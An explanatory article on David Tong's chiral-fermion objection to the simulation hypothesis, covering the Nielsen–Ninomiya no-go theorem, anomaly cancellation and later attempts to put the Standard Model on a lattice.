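# David Tong's chiral-fermion objection to the simulation hypothesis

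## What does Tong claim, and how firmly?

The simulation hypothesis is the claim that our world is a computation that someone in a larger world is running. David Tong, a theoretical physicist at the University of Cambridge, has argued against it since 2010. His argument starts from the fact that the weak nuclear force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay, treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently. Tong says nobody knows how to write the laws of such a force in the discrete form that a computer needs. If those laws cannot be run on a computer, then our world is not a computer simulation.

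The simulation hypothesis owes much of its present standing to the simulation argument, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003. The argument concerns ancestor simulations, which simulate the mental lives of historical people in enough detail for those people to be conscious. Bostrom argues that at least one of three propositions is true: nearly all civilisations like ours die out or stall before they can run ancestor simulations, nearly all civilisations that could run them choose not to, or nearly all people with experiences like ours live inside one. Only the third leads to the simulation hypothesis, so the argument alone does not establish that we live in a simulation. But if simulated people vastly outnumber the originals, and we cannot tell from experience which we are, we should bet on being simulated. According to the encyclopedia article *Simulation hypothesis*, Bostrom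 thinks he has empirical reasons for his three-way claim, which the ancient sceptical puzzles lacked. Findings in physics could therefore, in principle, bear on the claim.

### The physics in outline

The laws at issue are those of the Standard Model, the quantum field theory of all known particles and every known force except gravity. A field has a value at every point in space, as temperature does in a room. In a quantum field theory, the fields are fundamental and particles are ripples in them, so every electron in the universe is a ripple in the same electron field. Tong counted three force fields, twelve matter fields and the Higgs field, which gives the elementary particles their mass, in *What Is Quantum Field Theory and Why Is It Incomplete?*, an August 2022 conversation with the mathematician Steven Strogatz.

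Ripples in the matter fields are fermions, such as electrons and quarks. Every fermion has spin, a kind of built-in rotation. A massless fermion is right-handed if its spin points along its direction of motion and left-handed if its spin points the opposite way. Physicists call this handedness chirality. An electron, which has mass, combines a left-handed part with a right-handed part. In the basic equations of the Standard Model, the weak force acts only on the left-handed part.

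The physicist Chien-Shiung Wu found the decisive evidence for this lopsidedness in 1956. Her team cooled radioactive cobalt-60 almost to absolute zero in a magnetic field, so that the spins of the nuclei lined up, and counted the electrons that flew out as the nuclei decayed. More electrons left against the spin than along it. In a mirror parallel to the spin axis, the nuclei spin the other way but the electrons keep their direction, so more electrons appear to leave along the spin, which never happens in nature. A chiral gauge theory is one whose forces act differently on left-handed and right-handed fermions, as the weak force does.

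To compute with a field, physicists commonly replace continuous space, or space and time, with a grid of separate points called a lattice. They calculate the field only at those points, then repeat the calculation on finer and finer grids to see what the answers converge to. Using a grid doesn't commit them to the view that real space is one, just as weather forecasters can divide the atmosphere into cubes without believing it is made of them. Tong told the physicist Sean Carroll on the podcast *Mindscape* in July 2025 that the method has done very well with the strong nuclear force, which binds quarks into protons and is too hard to calculate by hand. The weak force is weak enough to calculate by hand, so nobody has needed a lattice version of it for practical purposes. Tong thinks this is largely why so few people have worked on the problem.

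### The objection in three premises

Tong has made his case informally, in talks, essays and interviews. The numbered steps below are a reconstruction, not his own wording.

1. The known laws of physics include a chiral gauge theory.
2. No chiral gauge theory can be put on a lattice.
3. A computer simulation of our world would have to run a lattice version of its known laws.

Therefore we do not live in a computer simulation.

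Wu's result and the decades of particle physics since then support the first premise. Tong also argues that a deeper theory would not remove chirality. Quantum effects called anomalies usually make a chiral gauge theory inconsistent, unless the charges of its particles cancel in specific sums. He told Carroll about a calculation with his student Nakarin Lohitsiri that shows how tight these conditions are. They took one family of particles (the electron, a neutrino, the up quark and the down quark), allowed the hypercharges, which determine the electric charges, to be any whole numbers, and asked which choices give a consistent theory. After a change of variables, the condition became X³ + Y³ = Z³. By Fermat's last theorem, that equation has no whole-number solutions except trivial ones, where one of the numbers is zero, and the trivial solution gives the charges the particles really have.

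Tong supports his second premise with the 1981 Nielsen–Ninomiya theorem, which shows that, under stated assumptions, a lattice theory has equal numbers of left-handed and right-handed fermions of each charge. Sometimes he says that nobody knows how to put the Standard Model on a lattice, which could soon stop being true. At other times he says that a theorem rules it out, which would be permanent, but only for lattice theories that meet the theorem's assumptions. In his 2012 magazine article *Is Quantum Reality Analog after All?*, Tong grants that such theorems are "only as strong as their assumptions".

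Tong argues least for the third premise. He told Strogatz that to simulate anything on a computer one first makes it discrete, and that if we cannot simulate the laws of physics then "no one else can either". He thus moves from the methods that physicists use now to the methods of any possible simulator.

Tong has been more careful about the difference between discreteness and computability. When a reader objected in 2011 on the forum of FQxI, the Foundational Questions Institute, that the two are different things, Tong agreed that there may be distinctions. He separated the claim that no one can write down a discrete version of the known laws from the claim that no one can simulate them. He could imagine someone writing down a discrete version and still being unable to simulate the laws because of the sign problem. In calculations with fermions, huge positive and negative contributions can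 nearly cancel, and the computing time needed to extract the small remainder may become enormous. A lattice version of the Standard Model would therefore remove the obstacle in premise 2, but would not by itself provide a working simulation.

### Where the integers come in

Tong first set out this argument about the lattice in print as a secondary point in essays on a remark by the nineteenth-century mathematician Leopold Kronecker, that God made the integers and all else is the work of man. Tong holds that in physics the reverse is true, because the laws deal in continuous quantities and whole numbers come out of them.

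His leading example is the hydrogen atom. An atom emits light only at certain colours, and whole numbers label the pattern. Niels Bohr assumed those numbers in his early quantum theory. Erwin Schrödinger's equation of 1925 contains no such integers, yet its solutions for hydrogen form a discrete series, much as the air in an organ pipe can move continuously but produces separate notes. Tong calls the integers emergent, meaning that they are outputs of the theory, not inputs. He says the same of particles, which are ripples of continuous fields.

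Tong questions other apparent whole numbers in physics. We can count the species of particle only if we ignore their interactions. A neutron can turn into a proton, an electron and a neutrino, and he asks whether we should then call it one particle, three or four. The number of dimensions of space is ambiguous in string theory, a candidate for a unified theory of physics. Tong accepts perhaps one true integer, the number of time dimensions, which is one.

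None of this is evidence against the simulation hypothesis. Computers solve Schrödinger's equation for hydrogen every day using rounded numbers, and they produce the correct discrete series. It also doesn't show that nature is continuous at every scale. Water looks smooth but consists of molecules, and many of Tong's colleagues suspect that the smooth fields of the Standard Model also have a discrete structure underneath. In response, Tong writes that after some forty years of work, physicists can put nearly every class of quantum field theory on a lattice except the one that contains the Standard Model. He takes this as a clue that nature has no underlying grid. He calls this the "second piece of evidence", and it is the only one of the two that bears on the simulation hypothesis.

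### From "probably" to "a way to evade it"

Tong's earliest statement is also among his most guarded. In the abstract for a talk at Trinity College, Cambridge, on 25 October, Tong (2010) promised evidence, "admittedly circumstantial", that the undiscovered laws of physics do not rest on the integers. He also denied that we live in the world of *The Matrix*, the 1999 film whose characters discover that their surroundings are computer-generated, but qualified the denial with "Probably" in brackets.

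The next year he entered "Physics and the Integers" in FQxI's essay contest on whether reality is digital or analog, and shared the second prize. In the closing paragraph, which a reader copied onto the FQxI forum, Tong acknowledges that the lattice evidence is weak, because it is hard to conclude much from a failure to solve a problem. He writes that the great progress of a decade earlier suggests this one is "probably just a very difficult issue" that fairly conventional techniques will settle. He included it "mostly as a warning shot" to people who find it obvious that nature is digital. After these caveats, he raises the possibility that the difficulty is a sign of something important, namely that the laws of physics are not discrete at heart and that we are not living inside a computer simulation.

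One of the contest's judges had already stated this more firmly when introducing the winners in Scientific American. *Is Reality Digital or Analog?* credited Tong with the observation that the handedness of matter "really does seem to require a true continuum". The magazine then ran the essay in its December 2012 issue, in what Tong, in *Explaining Science*, calls a slimmed-down version, which weakened or dropped some of the hedges. It changed "probably" to "quite possibly" and removed both the warning shot and the closing paragraph's mention of recent progress as a ground for optimism. It added that aspects of the problem "smell deeper", since the obstacles have close ties to topology and geometry. Whether Tong or an editor made these changes, they make the problem seem less likely to be an ordinary one.

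Both versions end with the sentence "We are not living inside a computer simulation." On its own it sounds like a firm conclusion, but in context it can be read as part of a supposition, because the sentence before it says only what the difficulty *may* mean. The magazine version has less surrounding text to correct that impression of firmness.

By 2021 Tong had a lecture on the subject, *Are we Living in the Matrix?* In the abstract for a colloquium at the Perimeter Institute in Canada on 3 February, Tong (2021) answers the title question with "No. Obviously not. It's a daft question." The question he finds interesting is whether anyone can simulate the known laws of physics on a computer, and he reports that the Nielsen–Ninomiya theorem rules this out. He does not use the theorem in the abstract to support his first answer, and he promises to discuss recent work on getting round it. According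 to a listener's account on Physics Forums (*Are we living in the matrix*), Tong ended the talk at Leiden with a numerical result that might be a breakthrough, though only for a world with one dimension of space.

An announcement of a talk to the Cambridge Skeptics, which gives no year, connects the two questions most directly but uses softer verbs. The answer is still no, "no doubt for many reasons", but here one of the reasons is that simulating the known laws "seems to be impossible", as the theorem "suggests".

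Tong is dismissive of the hypothesis. He told The Independent's *Do we live in a simulation?* that in fifty or a hundred years it will look "just as childish as the clockwork universe", and that learning it was true would barely change how physicists do experiments. But he also complained that its advocates never mention chirality, when anyone who takes the idea seriously has "to deal with" it. This complaint is weaker than the conclusion of the three premises, because it leaves open that the advocates might have an answer.

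In the 2022 interview with Strogatz, Tong states his conclusion conditionally, saying that "if you really buy this theorem," then we are not living in the Matrix. About a minute earlier, he said that space might well turn out not to be continuous, which seems at odds with the title thesis of his magazine article from ten years before.

According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2024), in *Does fermion doubling make the universe not a computer?*, Tong soon admits in the lecture that the claim to refute the simulation hypothesis is "clickbait", an excuse to talk about the physics, and jokes that his true argument against the hypothesis is that Elon Musk takes it seriously. The 2021 abstract similarly uses the daft question of whether we live in a simulation to introduce a better one.

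Tong's fullest account of what he believes about the theorem came in the 2025 conversation with Carroll. He begins by saying, as strongly as he ever has, that the laws of physics cannot be simulated on a computer because the theorem rules this out. Within a few minutes he says that he does not believe the theorem's conclusion: "I think there must be a way to evade it." He thinks whether space is discrete should depend on what happens at distances far too small for any experiment. Probing them directly would take a collider some fifteen orders of magnitude more powerful than the Large Hadron Collider, and he finds it odd that mathematics about the known laws should settle the matter. He thinks it more likely that one of the theorem's reasonable-looking assumptions must be dropped, and he had by then spent three or four years trying to find out which. In that exchange he draws no conclusion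 about whether we are simulated, and he could hardly base one on premise 2, which he expects to turn out false.

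## Why does a lattice give every left-handed particle a right-handed partner?

The unwanted partners already appear in one spatial dimension, where the mathematics is short. A massless fermion there can only move right or left at the speed of light, and its direction of motion corresponds to handedness in three dimensions. In units where the speed of light and the reduced Planck constant equal 1, a right-mover with momentum k has energy E = k and a left-mover has energy E = −k. A particle's velocity is the slope of its energy against its momentum, so the right-mover has velocity +1 and the left-mover has velocity −1.

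Half of these energies are negative. In empty space, fermions fill every negative-energy state, forming what physicists call the Dirac sea. Two fermions cannot share a state, so no others can drop into them. Low-energy experiments can only lift a fermion to just above zero energy or leave a hole just below it, so there is one kind of low-energy particle for each place where the energy curve crosses zero.

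### A ring of eight points

On a lattice, space consists only of points a distance a apart. A wave with momentum k has the value exp(ikna) at the nth point. Adding 2π/a to k multiplies this value by exp(2πin), which equals 1 for every whole number n, so k and k + 2π/a describe the same wave on the lattice. The possible momenta therefore form a circle of circumference 2π/a instead of an endless line.

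The right-mover's equation of motion contains the slope of its wave. On a lattice with spacing a, the simplest substitute for the slope is the value at the next point minus the value at the previous point, divided by 2a. This changes the energy from E = k to E = sin(ka)/a. The two formulas nearly agree for small k, but the sine is also zero at k = π/a. Near that point, where k = π/a + q and q is small, the energy is about −q, which is the energy of a left-mover, called the doubler.

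On a ring of eight points, a wave must fit round the ring a whole number of times, m, so ka = 2πm/8. The values of m from −3 to 4 cover all eight distinct waves. Their energies, in units of 1/a, are:

| m | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, sin(ka) | −0.71 | −1 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Continuous space, ka | −2.36 | −1.57 | −0.79 | 0 | 0.79 | 1.57 | 2.36 | 3.14 |

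The lattice energy rises through zero at m = 0. It falls through zero at m = 4, because the next wave, m = 5, is the same as m = −3. The m = 4 wave changes sign from each point to the next, so the two neighbours of any point have equal values. The simplest difference compares those two neighbours, so the most jagged wave on the ring has zero energy, the same as a flat one.

A finer grid does not remove the doubler. With sixteen points on the same ring and the same unit of energy, the m = 1 wave has energy 0.77, closer to the 0.79 of continuous space. But the downward crossing just moves to m = 8, and the waves on either side of it have energies of 0.77 and −0.77, so the doubler also behaves more like a massless particle in continuous space. As the spacing a shrinks, the doubler's momentum π/a grows without limit, but its energy, which determines how easily other particles can produce it,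 stays at zero.

Nielsen and Ninomiya's *A No-Go Theorem for Regularizing Chiral Fermions* (1981) uses a one-dimensional example of this kind to show why the doubler prevents the theory from being chiral. Both crossings belong to the same field, so both particles carry the same charge, and any force that acts on the wanted particle acts equally on its partner.

A different substitute for the slope, which adds (1 − cos ka)/a to the energy, moves the doubler from m = 4 to m = −2 but does not remove it. The new term still couples only neighbouring points. It leaves the wanted crossing at zero and lifts the m = 4 wave to an energy of 2. The eight energies, from m = −3 to m = 4, become 1, 0, −0.41, 0, 1, 2, 2.41 and 2.

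Every such repair fails because a continuous function on a circle returns to its starting value after one trip round, so it must cross zero downwards as often as upwards. (A curve might touch zero without crossing, but a slight change in the law would either remove the contact or turn it into two crossings, one in each direction.) The companion paper *Absence of Neutrinos on a Lattice (II)* (1981) extends this proof to fields with any number of components, each of whose energy curves closes on itself.

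### Three dimensions

A massless fermion in three dimensions has two energies for each momentum, one positive and one negative, and the two meet at zero momentum. The number of species is therefore the number of momenta at which two energies meet.

The simplest lattice version replaces each of the three components of momentum by its sine, as before. The levels meet where all three sines are zero, so each component must be either 0 or π/a, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 meeting points. Nielsen and Ninomiya (1981) open *Absence of Neutrinos on a Lattice (I)* with this example. Near π/a the sine slopes downwards, which reverses that component of the momentum. Reversing one axis is a mirror reflection and turns a right-handed particle into a left-handed one. Reversing two axes is a half-turn, which leaves handedness unchanged, and reversing all three changes handedness just as reversing one does.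 If the wanted particle is right-handed, there are four right-handed particles (one with no axis reversed, three with two reversed) and four left-handed ones (three with one axis reversed, one with all three reversed). Putting time on the lattice as well doubles the total to sixteen.

The general proof needs some topology. For a field with two components, the law of motion assigns an arrow to every momentum, and the gap between the two energy levels is twice the arrow's length. The levels meet where the arrow has zero length. On a small sphere around a right-handed meeting point, the arrows point outwards, or can be smoothly turned until they do, and they cover every direction once, which is called a winding of +1. Around a left-handed point they can be turned to point inwards, which also covers every direction once but with the opposite orientation, so the winding is −1.

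All the distinct momenta lie in a box that runs from −π/a to π/a along each axis. The winding over the box's surface equals the sum of the windings around the meeting points inside. Opposite faces of the box represent the same momenta, so they carry identical arrows. Because the two faces have opposite outward directions, their contributions to the winding cancel. This holds for all three pairs of faces, so the total winding is zero and there must be as many right-handed points as left-handed ones.

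Nielsen and Ninomiya extend this argument to any number of field components, using the quantum state of a level in place of the arrow. Their second proof is more like the one-dimensional case. They draw closed curves through all the meeting points. Each curve climbs from the lower level to the upper at points of one handedness and descends at points of the other, and because it is closed, it must climb as often as it descends. The physicist Daniel Friedan (1982) later gave a technically more complete proof for lattices of any odd dimension.

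### The theorem and its assumptions

The Nielsen–Ninomiya theorem applies to each combination of charges separately, and it requires the lattice theory to meet these conditions:

- Locality: the coupling between two points falls off with distance fast enough to make the energy a smooth function of momentum, except possibly where levels meet.
- Translation invariance: the same law holds at every lattice point. Otherwise momentum would not label the states, and there would be no circle to go round.
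- Hermiticity: the matrix that gives the energies equals its own conjugate transpose. This makes every energy a real number and keeps the total probability at one as time passes.
- A conserved charge: some charge stays exactly constant, even in processes at the scale of the lattice spacing. It must also be a sum of contributions from small regions and take only separate values, such as multiples of a basic unit.
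- No interactions: the fermions move freely. The proof leaves out terms in which four or more fermion fields meet, on the ground that such terms cause scattering and leave the energy curves as they are.

Putting the left-handed electron and neutrino on such a lattice also produces a right-handed electron and neutrino with the same hypercharge, and the weak force acts on these too. The asymmetry that Wu found would disappear. It would also be hard to explain why nobody has seen the partners. Nielsen and Ninomiya ask why a left-handed particle and a right-handed one with equal charges would not combine into a massive particle, since their charges allow it.

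Two exceptions in the original papers show that the assumptions are necessary. The first gives up locality. It keeps E = k all the way round the circle, with the energy jumping from π/a to −π/a where the ends join. The curve then crosses zero only once, at k = 0, so there is no doubler. But in terms of positions rather than momenta, this law couples each point to every other, with strength 1/(na) for a point n steps away. The tenth neighbour still has a tenth of the influence of the nearest one, whereas the simplest lattice version couples only nearest neighbours. The physicists Sidney Drell, Marvin Weinstein and Shimon Yankielowicz proposed a theory of this kind in 1976. Nielsen and Ninomiya object that the jump gives some particles infinite velocity, since velocity is the slope of the energy curve.

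The second exception drops the requirement of an exactly conserved charge that varies in steps. A fermion with a conserved charge needs a field whose values are complex numbers. If the values are real, the wave at momentum −k is fixed by the wave at k, so two meeting points at opposite momenta describe a single particle. Nielsen and Ninomiya use this to build a local lattice theory with exactly one two-component fermion at low energy. They can give it either a charge that is nearly constant at low energies but changes in processes at the lattice scale, or an exactly conserved charge that varies continuously. Both versions are counterexamples to the general claim that chiral fermions cannot exist on a lattice, but neither gives the Standard Model, whose charges are conserved and come in fixed ratios.

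### Anomalies and the missing inconsistency

Tong's explanation of how a lattice affects handedness involves anomalies, and the ring of eight points shows how they arise.

Fermions initially occupy the three negative-energy waves, m = −3, −2 and −1. An electric field is then switched on round the ring, which steadily raises the momentum of every charged particle. After two steps, the fermions occupy m = −1, 0 and 1. The fermion at m = 1 has positive energy and counts as a new right-mover. The wave m = −3, next to the downward crossing, is now empty, and this hole in the sea counts as an antiparticle of the doubler, with the opposite charge. There are still three fermions, so the total charge has not changed.

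In continuous space, the line E = k crosses zero energy only once, going upward. The field lifts right-movers out of the sea, and because the sea has no bottom, no holes appear to balance them. The total charge therefore increases, which is the anomaly. If this is the charge the force acts on, the theory is inconsistent, because the force's equations make sense only when that charge is conserved.

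In three dimensions, an electric and a magnetic field together have the same effect. Each species changes the total charge in proportion to the cube of its own charge. Two factors of the charge come from the species' response to the two fields, and the third comes from the charge each new particle carries. Left-handed and right-handed species contribute with opposite signs, so a chiral theory can still conserve charge if these contributions add up to zero.

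For the Standard Model, the charge to check is hypercharge. *Electroweak Interactions*, a chapter of Tong's Cambridge lecture notes on the Standard Model, lists the values for one family of particles. In units of one sixth they are whole numbers. Each quark comes in three varieties, called colours, so the quarks count several times:

| Fermion | Hypercharge | Copies | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
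| Left-handed up and down quarks | 1 | 6 | 6 × 1 = 6 |
| Right-handed up quark | 4 | 3 | 3 × (−64) = −192 |
| Right-handed down quark | −2 | 3 | 3 × 8 = 24 |
| Left-handed electron and neutrino | −3 | 2 | 2 × (−27) = −54 |
| Right-handed electron | −6 | 1 | 216 |

The total is 6 − 192 + 24 − 54 + 216 = 0. The quarks contribute −162 and the electron and neutrino contribute +162, so neither group would make a consistent theory without the other. The same charges also satisfy further conditions involving the strong force, the weak force and gravity. The gravitational condition, for instance, compares the sums of the charges instead of their cubes, and the sum is zero for the left-handed particles and also for the right-handed ones.

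Tong told Strogatz that the consistency conditions arise, at least in some ways of calculating, because space is continuous. A finite lattice, like the ring, has finitely many states and no bottomless sea from which charge could appear, so its equations are consistent whatever charges one chooses. If a lattice could hold a single left-handed fermion with any charge, it would provide a consistent version of a theory known to be inconsistent. The doublers prevent this by giving every fermion a partner of the same charge and opposite handedness, so that the cubes of their charges cancel in the consistency conditions.

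This explains why a lattice cannot hold an inconsistent chiral theory, but not why it should exclude the Standard Model, whose anomalies cancel without any doublers. Nielsen and Ninomiya noted in 1981 that an anomaly argument by the physicists Luuk Karsten and Jan Smit would still allow the Standard Model on a lattice, and that their own theorem must therefore be stronger. It is stronger because it treats each combination of charges separately. For free fermions, the quarks do not affect the count of electrons, so it makes no difference that −162 and +162 add up to zero. With interactions, species of different charge affect one another, and the proof no longer applies. A lattice theory that excluded only the inconsistent cases would fit Tong's explanation just as well as the theorem does.

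### The range of the theorem

Nielsen and Ninomiya left open the possibility that nature is a lattice. In their first paper they present three options: giving up the idea of a fundamental lattice, one of the assumptions, or the accepted account of the weak force. They reject only the third option. In the shorter paper they compare the situation to the one before relativity, when physicists had to abandon a belief that had seemed reasonable, and invite the reader to "play the role of Einstein" and find the belief that must be abandoned this time.

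That paper also casts doubt on whether discreteness causes the problem. It contains a second theorem, which covers any method of controlling the infinities that quantum field theory produces at very short distances, with or without a lattice. If the method respects the symmetry behind the charges and the fermions don't interact directly with one another, the number of fermions with each combination of charges is conserved. But the correct anomaly requires that number to change when there are unequal numbers of left-handed and right-handed species, so no such method can reproduce it. Nielsen and Ninomiya point out that two standard methods that keep space continuous have the same problem. The difficulty with chiral fermions is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that space is continuous.

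The lattice theorem is about a class of equations for fields on a regular grid, and its proof doesn't involve algorithms, memory or what a machine can calculate. Nielsen and Ninomiya hoped to include irregular lattices, but the 1981 proof assumes translation invariance, which excludes them. The proof covers continuous time, and also the discrete imaginary time that physicists use as a technical device in many lattice calculations. A computer that updates a simulated world one step at a time would be working in discrete real time, where energy also runs round a circle. It is then unclear which of two energies is lower or which states belong in the Dirac sea. Nielsen and Ninomiya noted that this might complicate their argument, but left the case aside because it was not popular.

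## Can the Standard Model be put on a lattice some other way?

Physicists already routinely simulate the strong force on a lattice. The force acts the same way on left-handed and right-handed quarks, so a lattice with equal numbers of each suits it. Most of the proton's mass comes from the motion and interactions of its quarks and the gluons that bind them, and lattice calculations have explained that mass from first principles, according to Newsroom America's *Physicist Proposes Candidate Lattice Definition of the Standard Model* (2026). Hand calculations suffice for most work on the weak force, but they treat the force as a small correction to free motion and proceed by successive approximations, which do not define a theory exactly. The physicist Nathaniel Craig (2026) remarks in *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions* that the Standard Model has lacked a complete definition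 since its inception, and a lattice version could supply one.

### Heavy doublers and distant walls

In the 1970s the physicist Kenneth Wilson found a way to make the doublers heavy. In one dimension, it starts with two fields of equal charge, a right-mover and a left-mover, each with a doubler at k = π/a. Wilson's term turns each field into the other with strength (1 − cos ka)/a, which is zero for the flat wave and 2/a at the doublers. The energies become plus and minus (2/a) sin(ka/2) for k between 0 and π/a. On the ring of eight points, the positive energies from m = 0 to m = 4 are 0, 0.77, 1.41, 1.85 and 2, so only the flat wave still has zero energy. The two doublers have combined into a massive particle, and its mass grows without limit as the grid gets finer. (Adding the same expression to the energy of a single field only moves the doubler, because a single field has nothing to combine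 with.)

This breaks chiral symmetry, the freedom to treat left-handed and right-handed particles as separate kinds. With the strong force, the problem shrinks as the grid gets finer. But the method fails for the weak force, because only the left-handed electron carries weak charge, so a term that turns left-handed electrons into right-handed ones, or the reverse, does not conserve that charge.

In 1992, the physicist David Kaplan proposed a way to keep left-handed and right-handed fermions apart. In the simplest version, space gains a fourth dimension and becomes a slab with two three-dimensional faces. Fermions are heavy inside the slab but massless on its faces, left-handed on one and right-handed on the other. The lattice as a whole still has equal numbers of each, as Nielsen and Ninomiya proved it must. But the mixing between the faces falls off exponentially with the slab's thickness,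 so chiral symmetry is almost exact.

For the strong force, the fermions on the two faces together make an ordinary quark. The arrangement fails for the weak force. Its field runs through the whole slab, so the right-handed fermions on the far face carry weak charge too. These are mirror fermions, which have the same charges as the wanted fermions but the opposite handedness. Cutting the field off partway through the slab does not help, because the equations of the force require charge to be conserved, and at the cut it would not be.

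Kaplan's later proposal, *Chiral gauge theory at the boundary between topological phases* (2023), replaces the slab with a body with only one surface, such as a ball, so there is no far face where mirror fermions could appear. The force field is defined on the surface, and the theory needs a rule for extending it into the interior. *Gauge field flow for chiral gauge theories on a disk boundary* (2026) studies such a rule for a disc.

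### An exact symmetry on the grid

A lattice theory can have chiral symmetry without an extra dimension. Let D be the lattice version of the operator in a massless fermion's equation of motion, and let γ₅ be the matrix that multiplies right-handed fermions by +1 and left-handed ones by −1. In continuous space, chiral symmetry means that γ₅D + Dγ₅ = 0, and the no-go theorem, as usually stated for D, assumes that this equation also holds on the lattice. In 1982 Paul Ginsparg and Wilson proposed a weaker condition, γ₅D + Dγ₅ = aDγ₅D, whose right-hand side vanishes as the lattice spacing a goes to zero.

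Herbert Neuberger found an operator that satisfies this condition, building on the overlap method he had developed with Rajamani Narayanan. It amounts to Kaplan's slab with the heavy interior integrated out. The recipe, which Craig sets out, takes a matrix built from Wilson's operator and replaces each eigenvalue with +1 or −1 according to its sign. For free fermions, the resulting D is zero for the flat wave and 2/a for every doubler. Martin Lüscher then showed that the theory has an exact chiral symmetry at any spacing, provided one measures handedness with γ₅(1 − aD) instead of γ₅. The two measures agree for the flat wave, where D is zero, and give opposite answers for a doubler, where aD is 2.

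The new definition of handedness causes a problem when the weak force is present, because D then depends on the force field, so different fermion waves count as left-handed in different configurations of the field. A lattice calculation adds up contributions from all configurations, and the fermions multiply each contribution by a complex number. The overlap method determines the size of this number but not its phase (its angle in the complex plane). A physicist must choose the phase for every configuration so that it varies smoothly, barely depends on distant parts of the lattice, and respects the symmetry of the force.

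In 1999 Lüscher solved this problem for abelian forces, in which each particle's charge is a single number, as in electromagnetism. He proved that a suitable choice exists when the cubes of the charges cancel, as they must in continuous space. His proof covers only "admissible" fields, which are weak around every smallest square of the grid. Physicists expect this restriction to make no difference as the grid gets finer, at least for forces that weaken at short distances, as the strong force does.

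Lüscher's theories are counterexamples to Tong's premise 2, that no chiral gauge theory can be put on a lattice. He published them more than a decade before Tong first made his argument. They did not refute the narrower claim that nobody could put the Standard Model on a lattice, because the weak and strong forces are nonabelian. Lüscher's proof shrinks the field steadily to zero, and an abelian field stays admissible throughout. Craig explains that in a nonabelian field, two contributions that nearly cancel can shrink at different rates, so the field can become inadmissible on the way. Daisuke Kadoh and Yoshio Kikukawa later treated the weak force and hypercharge together, but only for fields without hypercharge magnetic flux through the lattice.

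### Making only the mirror fermions heavy

Tong has worked on a strategy that aims to keep the mirror fermions but make them too heavy to notice. Estia Eichten and John Preskill proposed it in 1986. An ordinary mass term joins two fermions of opposite handedness and equal charge. The only such partner for a mirror fermion is the fermion that is meant to stay light, so the term would make both heavy. In the Standard Model, the Higgs field fills space and breaks the symmetry of the weak force, which lets fermions gain mass despite their mismatched charges. *Symmetric Mass Generation* (Wang and You, 2022) reviews a different mechanism, in which interactions make fermions heavy without breaking the symmetry. The Nielsen–Ninomiya proof assumes free fermions, so it does not rule this out.

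The mechanism can work only if the anomalies of the mirror fermions cancel. On the ring, even a weak electric field lifts massless fermions out of the sea. If the charges produced this way did not add up to zero, some light particles would have to carry the difference, so the mirror fermions could not all be heavy.

Physicists test the idea on the 3-4-5-0 model, set in a world with one dimension of space. It has two left-movers, with charges 3 and 4, and two right-movers, with charges 5 and 0. In one dimension the anomaly depends on the squares of the charges instead of their cubes, because there is no magnetic field to respond to. The squares cancel because 3² + 4² = 5² + 0². No left-mover has the same charge as a right-mover, so an ordinary mass term would violate charge conservation. But some processes that involve six fermions conserve it:

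- 3 + 5 + 0 + 0 = 4 + 4
- 3 + 3 + 4 + 0 = 5 + 5

In the first process, for example, fermions with charges 3, 5, 0 and 0 turn into two fermions with charge 4. Each process can make one combination of left-movers and right-movers heavy, so together they can make all four mirrors heavy.

In earlier numerical tests of the strategy, strong interactions usually made fermions pair up throughout space, which broke the symmetry and gave the wanted fermions a mass too. *Symmetric Mass Generation in the 1+1 Dimensional Chiral Fermion...* (2022) reports a better result for the 3-4-5-0 model. It applies two sets of six-fermion interactions to the mirrors alone and finds the lowest-energy state with a numerical method for chains of quantum particles. Above a critical interaction strength, the mirrors became heavy, the symmetry survived, and the wanted fermions stayed massless.

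Zakharov, Ueda and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetric mass generation of interacting chiral fermions on a one-dimensional lattice*, tested the mechanism without mirrors. They gave up locality by letting fermions hop between distant points, so each field had a single direction of motion and no doubler. The interactions again made the fermions heavy. The lowest-energy state remained unique, whereas a broken symmetry would have produced several.

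Tong himself has looked for a mechanism that would also work in three dimensions, starting with *Gapped Chiral Fermions* (2020), written with Shlomo Razamat. *Comments on Symmetric Mass Generation in 2d and 4d* (Tong, 2021) uses an additional strong force to make chiral fermions heavy without breaking their symmetry, and its cases include the fermions of the Standard Model. Some of its examples rely on known properties of supersymmetric theories, whose extra symmetry makes strong forces easier to analyse, while others rely on conjectures about theories without that symmetry. The paper treats space as continuous, so it supports one step of the mirror strategy but does not provide a lattice theory.

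In one dimension, physicists have since included the force too. In *Chiral Lattice Gauge Theories from Symmetry Disentanglers* (2026), Thorngren, Preskill and Fidkowski built a 3-4-5-0 model that they can solve exactly. A symmetry is usually required to act on each point separately, but they let the charge at each point depend on neighbouring points. Where the anomalies cancel, a short sequence of local operations makes the symmetry act on each point separately again, so the force can be added to the lattice in the standard way.

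Their model has infinitely many states at each point. Lootens and Singh (2026), in *Simulating a chiral gauge theory*, replaced these with a finite number and ran the first simulation of the 3-4-5-0 model with its force included. They let the force field take only six values and gave each point of their chain 1,296 states. Theory predicts that a single massless fermion, with a left-moving and a right-moving part, remains at low energy. They found 1.002 ± 0.001 for a quantity that should equal 1 for such a particle.

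### The Standard Model itself

Thorngren and colleagues argue that a related construction works in three dimensions for hypercharge. They treat every fermion as left-handed by replacing right-handed particles with their antiparticles. Each colour of quark then supplies four fermions, but the electron and neutrino together supply only three. The method needs groups of four, so they add a neutrino with no charge at all. They give explicit operations for the charges but only a plausible argument that the unwanted fermions become heavy, and they do not include the weak and strong forces.

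In October 2026 Craig solved the phase problem for the Standard Model's fermions and all three of its forces. He uses overlap fermions, so he gives up the ordinary definition of handedness but keeps the symmetry of the forces exact. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra led the detailed proof, following Craig's strategy, and the proof checker Lean accepted a formal version.

The proof constructs a smooth field from the values on the original grid instead of shrinking the field. It then samples the smooth field on grids with a third of the original spacing, a ninth, and so on. Craig calculates how the phase changes from each grid to the next. When he adds up these changes, the intermediate phases cancel, leaving only the difference in phase between the original grid and the finest one. Each refinement multiplies the number of points in space and time by 81, so the sum could grow without limit. Anomaly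 cancellation removes the largest terms, and the rest shrink fast enough for the sum to converge. Craig also proves that the phase returns to its starting value after any closed path through the admissible fields, so the choice of phase is consistent.

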